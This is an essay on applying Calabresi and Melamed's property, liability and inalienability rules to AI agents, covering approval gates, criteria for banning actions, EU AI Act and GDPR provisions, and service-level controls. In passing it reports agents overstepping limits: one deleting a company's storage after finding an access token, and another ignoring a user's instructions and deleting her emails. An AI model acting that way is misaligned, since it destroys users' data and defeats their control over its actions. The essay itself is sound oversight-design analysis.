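An entitlement is something the law lets a person have or do, such as owning a house or playing music at night. Calabresi and Melamed describe three rules for protecting one. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent but must pay an amount that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have demanded more. Under an inalienability rule, the holder can't sell the entitlement.

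All three rules can protect the same house. The owner can turn down a neighbour's offer, the government can take the house for a road if it pays the official value, and a sale the owner agrees to while drunk is invalid.

For agents, the three rules correspond to approval, liability and prohibition. A marketing agent needs a customer's approval before it puts her photograph in an advert. A purchasing agent that finds cheaper chairs can cancel an existing order without the supplier's consent, because the company will normally owe only damages for breaking the contract. A campaign agent may never buy a vote, even from a voter who wants to sell.

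An approval gate works like a property rule only if the person who approves is the person who would be harmed. If the marketing agent asks the company's manager about the photograph and the manager clicks "yes", the customer has not agreed to anything.

### When payment is enough

Asking for consent can cost more than the entitlement is worth. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) imagine a town that wants to build a park on land with 1,000 owners. Each owner can hold out for a huge price, so the town may never get its park even if the sale could leave everyone better off. A liability rule avoids this problem because, as *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains, whoever values the entitlement most can take it and pay damages, which produces the same result as a successful negotiation. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a blog post on the 1972 article, gives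 the usual guideline of using property rules when the value is hard to determine and bargaining is cheap, and liability rules when the value is clearer and bargaining is expensive.

Agents could make consent more practical, because two agents may be able to negotiate in seconds what would take their users a week. But this helps only people who have an agent, or who at least know that someone else's agent is about to affect them.

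Payment also works only if whoever makes the decision expects to pay for all the harm. Suppose an online marketplace saves $30,000 a year by letting an agent publish fraud warnings about sellers without human review. Once a year the agent accuses an honest seller, who loses $100,000. A court would award only $40,000 because the rest of the loss is hard to prove, and only half of these sellers sue, so the marketplace expects to pay $20,000 a year. It gains $10,000 a year, although the warnings cost the sellers $70,000 more than they save the marketplace. If the marketplace had only $10,000 in assets, it would expect to pay just $5,000.

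Having a person check the warnings would use up the $30,000 saving. It would still be worthwhile if the person prevented at least 30% of the harm.

Damages that only equal the harm can also undermine consent. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if a thief only had to pay for what he stole, owners would lose the right to refuse a sale, and they see this as a reason for criminal punishment. A provider is in a similar position if its agent skips an approval gate and it then pays only for the victim's loss.

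### Criteria for a ban

These arguments suggest banning agents from an action if all of the following are true:

- A mistake would cause severe harm.
- Nobody could restore what was lost.
- Money would not make up for the loss, or nobody could pay enough.
- Leaving the action to a person would cost little.

The third condition has two parts because either is enough to make liability fail. Money can't make up for a death, however rich the defendant is, and a full award is useless if the defendant is bankrupt and no insurer will cover the risk.

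A ban here means that the agent can't carry out the action even if its user approves, but a person still can, so it is milder than a true inalienability rule. The agent can do all the preparation, but the person has to log in and take the last step. This takes more effort than clicking "yes" on a prompt, and a hijacked agent can't do it because it doesn't have the credential.

A company could instead apply the permission rule for approval gates each time, but it usually has too little data on rare actions to estimate the error rate.

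All four actions in the following table could cause severe harm, but the criteria give different results.

| Action | Can anyone restore the loss? | Would money make up for it? | Could anyone pay? | Cost of leaving it to a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only backup | Not if the live data is lost too | Partly | Often not in full, because of liability caps | Almost none | Ban |
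| Publishing an accusation about a named person | No | Partly | Depends on the publisher | Usually a short delay | Ban |
| Moving a client's life savings | Sometimes | Mostly | A bank could, but a small start-up could not | A few minutes | Ban unless someone guarantees the money |
| Changing a patient's treatment | Often not | No | Usually, through insurance | Sometimes a life | Ban only outside limits set by a doctor |

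#### The only backup

An agent should not be allowed to delete the only backup of live data. The deletion does no visible harm while the live data is still there, so the mistake is easy to miss until the live copy fails. It is also rarely urgent. Even when EU law requires personal data to be erased, it usually allows a month, which is plenty of time for an employee to do it.

A ban on deleting files is also easy to enforce. Amazon's cloud storage has a "compliance mode" in which nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a file before a date the customer has chosen. Calabresi and Melamed compare such self-imposed limits to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. However, a company that locks the wrong files has to pay to store them until the lock expires.

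#### The accusation

An agent should not be allowed to publish accusations against people, because a false accusation can end a career and a correction seldom reaches everyone who read the accusation. The agent can still collect the evidence and write a draft for a person to publish. It could also send a private report to a bank's fraud team, where staff can check the claim before anyone acts on it.

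A company can ban its own agents from publishing accusations without supervision, but a law imposing the same ban would be more controversial. American courts have traditionally refused to forbid defamatory statements in advance, because of the danger to free speech, and have left victims to sue for damages. A law that applied only to unsupervised software would restrict less speech, since any person could still publish the same words. A court might object anyway, particularly if the law also covered true accusations.

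#### The life savings

A financial loss can be repaid, so whether an agent should be allowed to risk one depends mainly on who would pay. Suppose a financial adviser's agent sends a client's $400,000 to a fraudster. If a large bank runs the agent, it could refund the client, but a two-person start-up could not. The start-up's agent should therefore not be able to make such a transfer unless an insurer or a bank has guaranteed the full amount.

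The guarantee would also have to pay quickly. A retired client who waits two years for a refund may have to sell their home, and the refund will not cover that loss.

#### The treatment

Banning agents from ever changing a patient's treatment would do serious harm. Some insulin pumps measure blood sugar and adjust the dose every few minutes, day and night, which no nurse could do. Implanted defibrillators shock the heart without anyone's approval, because the patient would die waiting for it.

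These devices work within limits a doctor has set for the patient. The same approach would suit an AI agent in a hospital. It could adjust a drip within an approved range, but only a doctor could change the drug or go outside the range. The hospital would still need evidence that the agent is safe within those limits, as it would for a pump.

### What the law requires in late 2026

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

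The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. *Article 14*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

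Generally, none of this requires a person to approve an action in advance. A stop button would not have saved a database that an agent deleted in nine seconds, and nobody can reverse a disclosure.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although wrongful arrests and deportations are among the hardest consequences of a false match to undo.

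High-risk systems were supposed to meet these requirements from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which according to National Law Review includes employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A provider that has put a system on the market by the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design.

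Of the four test actions, only changing a patient's treatment is likely to be covered, and only if the agent is part of a medical device. A coding agent that deletes a company's backups is normally not a high-risk system under the Act.

#### New prohibitions

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent and one covering child sexual abuse material. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the ban on intimate images is a property rule, because the person in the image can consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material is closer to an inalienability rule, because nobody can consent on a child's behalf.

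Both bans also apply to general-purpose systems if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A legislature could ban certain agent actions in the same way. A provider would not break the law merely because someone found a way around good safeguards, but it would have to fix the weakness.

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

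Reviewing a decision after it is made works well for a refused loan, because the bank can still grant the loan, but it works badly for irreversible decisions. If an agent gives a donated kidney to the wrong patient, doctors can't give it to the right one after a review.

Companies can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. But Article 22 covers only decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to most backup deletions. It is also unclear whether publishing an accusation counts as a decision.

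In 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that national governments appeared to have dropped the change from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on their position. They must still agree on a final text with the European Parliament, and the existing Article 22 applies until then.

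#### American state laws

Some American states reserve certain medical decisions for people. Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, a health insurer can't deny a claim as medically unnecessary until a medical director has personally reviewed it, and the director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own, although therapists may use it for administrative work.

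The Arizona law restricts only refusals, so insurers can still let software approve claims and keep most of the time saved by automation. Wrongly refusing a claim can harm a patient's health, whereas wrongly approving one costs the insurer money. A company could similarly let its agents create backups but not delete them.

### Limits set by the service

The services an agent uses can often block actions that a law or company policy can only forbid. A service's API determines which requests it accepts and what information each must contain. Desai and Riedl argue in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that these limits can restrain software better than the law restrains human agents. An employee willing to risk being sued can exceed her authority, and the law punishes her afterwards. The threat of punishment doesn't deter software, but software can't force a service to carry out a request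 that the service rejects.

In one example, a historian called Marla tells an agent to buy any references it can find to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that competing pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million, as happened to a real book about flies in 2011. It places the order, but Marla's card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. She could also have asked her bank to alert her to any purchase over $250. If an agent causes too many returns and disputed charges, shops and banks can refuse to deal with it.

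The example works because $24 million is so extreme. If Marla's credit limit were $10,000, the agent could buy her a $9,000 book she couldn't afford. Card companies set limits mainly to avoid losing their own money, and a bank may let a customer transfer far more from a savings account than they could borrow.

An API also restrains an agent only if the API's designers have left out or restricted dangerous requests. Railway's API accepted the request to delete PocketOS's storage. Some agents don't need a special interface. Desai and Riedl mention OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer and can execute any command the user could type, including those that delete files. It ignored a Meta security researcher's instructions about archiving her emails and deleted them.

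For harmful speech, Desai and Riedl rely mainly on value alignment, training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training may make false accusations less common, but it can't guarantee that an agent never publishes one. A social network's software can't reliably distinguish false accusations from true ones either. The only dependable way to enforce the ban is to deny the agent permission to post, which also blocks harmless posts such as a shop's new opening hours.

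#### Checking each action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which determines what data an agent can reach, from action control, which checks what it may do at the moment it acts. Most of the bans in the table need action control. A storage service could let an agent read and write files but refuse to delete one unless another copy exists. A bank could reject any transfer that puts an agent's monthly total above a fixed limit, and a hospital's prescribing system could reject a dose outside the doctor's range.

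Each service has to identify which requests come from an agent, but an agent that uses the same website and login as its user may look exactly like the user. In that case, the service can apply the limit to everyone, as Railway does with its 48-hour delay, or require something the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key. The key has to stay out of the agent's reach, unlike the token that PocketOS's agent found.

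Services don't always have a reason to refuse certain requests from agents. Extra checks annoy customers, and a liability cap may protect the service if something goes wrong. A legal duty to refuse these requests would help, because a storage company, for example, could then add the check without losing customers to a less careful competitor.

### The precautionary principle

The case for bans doesn't require proof that agents will make many mistakes. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a danger is not a good reason to delay preventing it. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It calls for cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, even without full scientific certainty.

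The argument applies to agents with little change. Regulators usually learn from accidents by investigating them and changing the rules. That is acceptable if the victims can recover, but the first victims of an irreversible action cannot, and only other people benefit from the new rules. A legislature can repeal a ban that turns out to be unnecessary.

The American law professor Cass Sunstein has long argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle defeats itself, because precautions create risks too. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also delays drugs that would have saved lives. In a 2006 article he extended this objection to irreversible harm. Money spent on preventing one danger can't be spent on preventing another, and the deaths a precaution causes are as irreversible as those it prevents. He also pointed out that almost everything is irreversible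 in a trivial sense, since even an afternoon spent playing tennis can't be recovered.

If a hospital agent would save three patients a year by correcting wrong doses at night but kill one through its own mistakes, banning it would save one patient a year and let three die. The ban might still be popular, because the family of a patient killed by the agent would know what had happened, while the families of the three who died under the ban would never learn that the agent could have helped.

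Sunstein still accepted that it can be worth giving something up to avoid serious and irreversible harm, for the same reason that it can be worth waiting before deleting an archive. His objection is strong against a complete ban on agents changing treatment, but weak against a ban on agents deleting the only backup, because almost nobody suffers if a person has to delete it instead.

A ban also prevents people from finding out whether the agent has improved enough that the ban is no longer needed. A hospital can partly solve this by having the agent record what it would have prescribed and comparing that with what the doctors prescribed. A long run of decisions without a serious mistake would be good evidence that the agent is safe for similar patients. If the ban expired after three years unless the legislature renewed it, someone would have to review those records.
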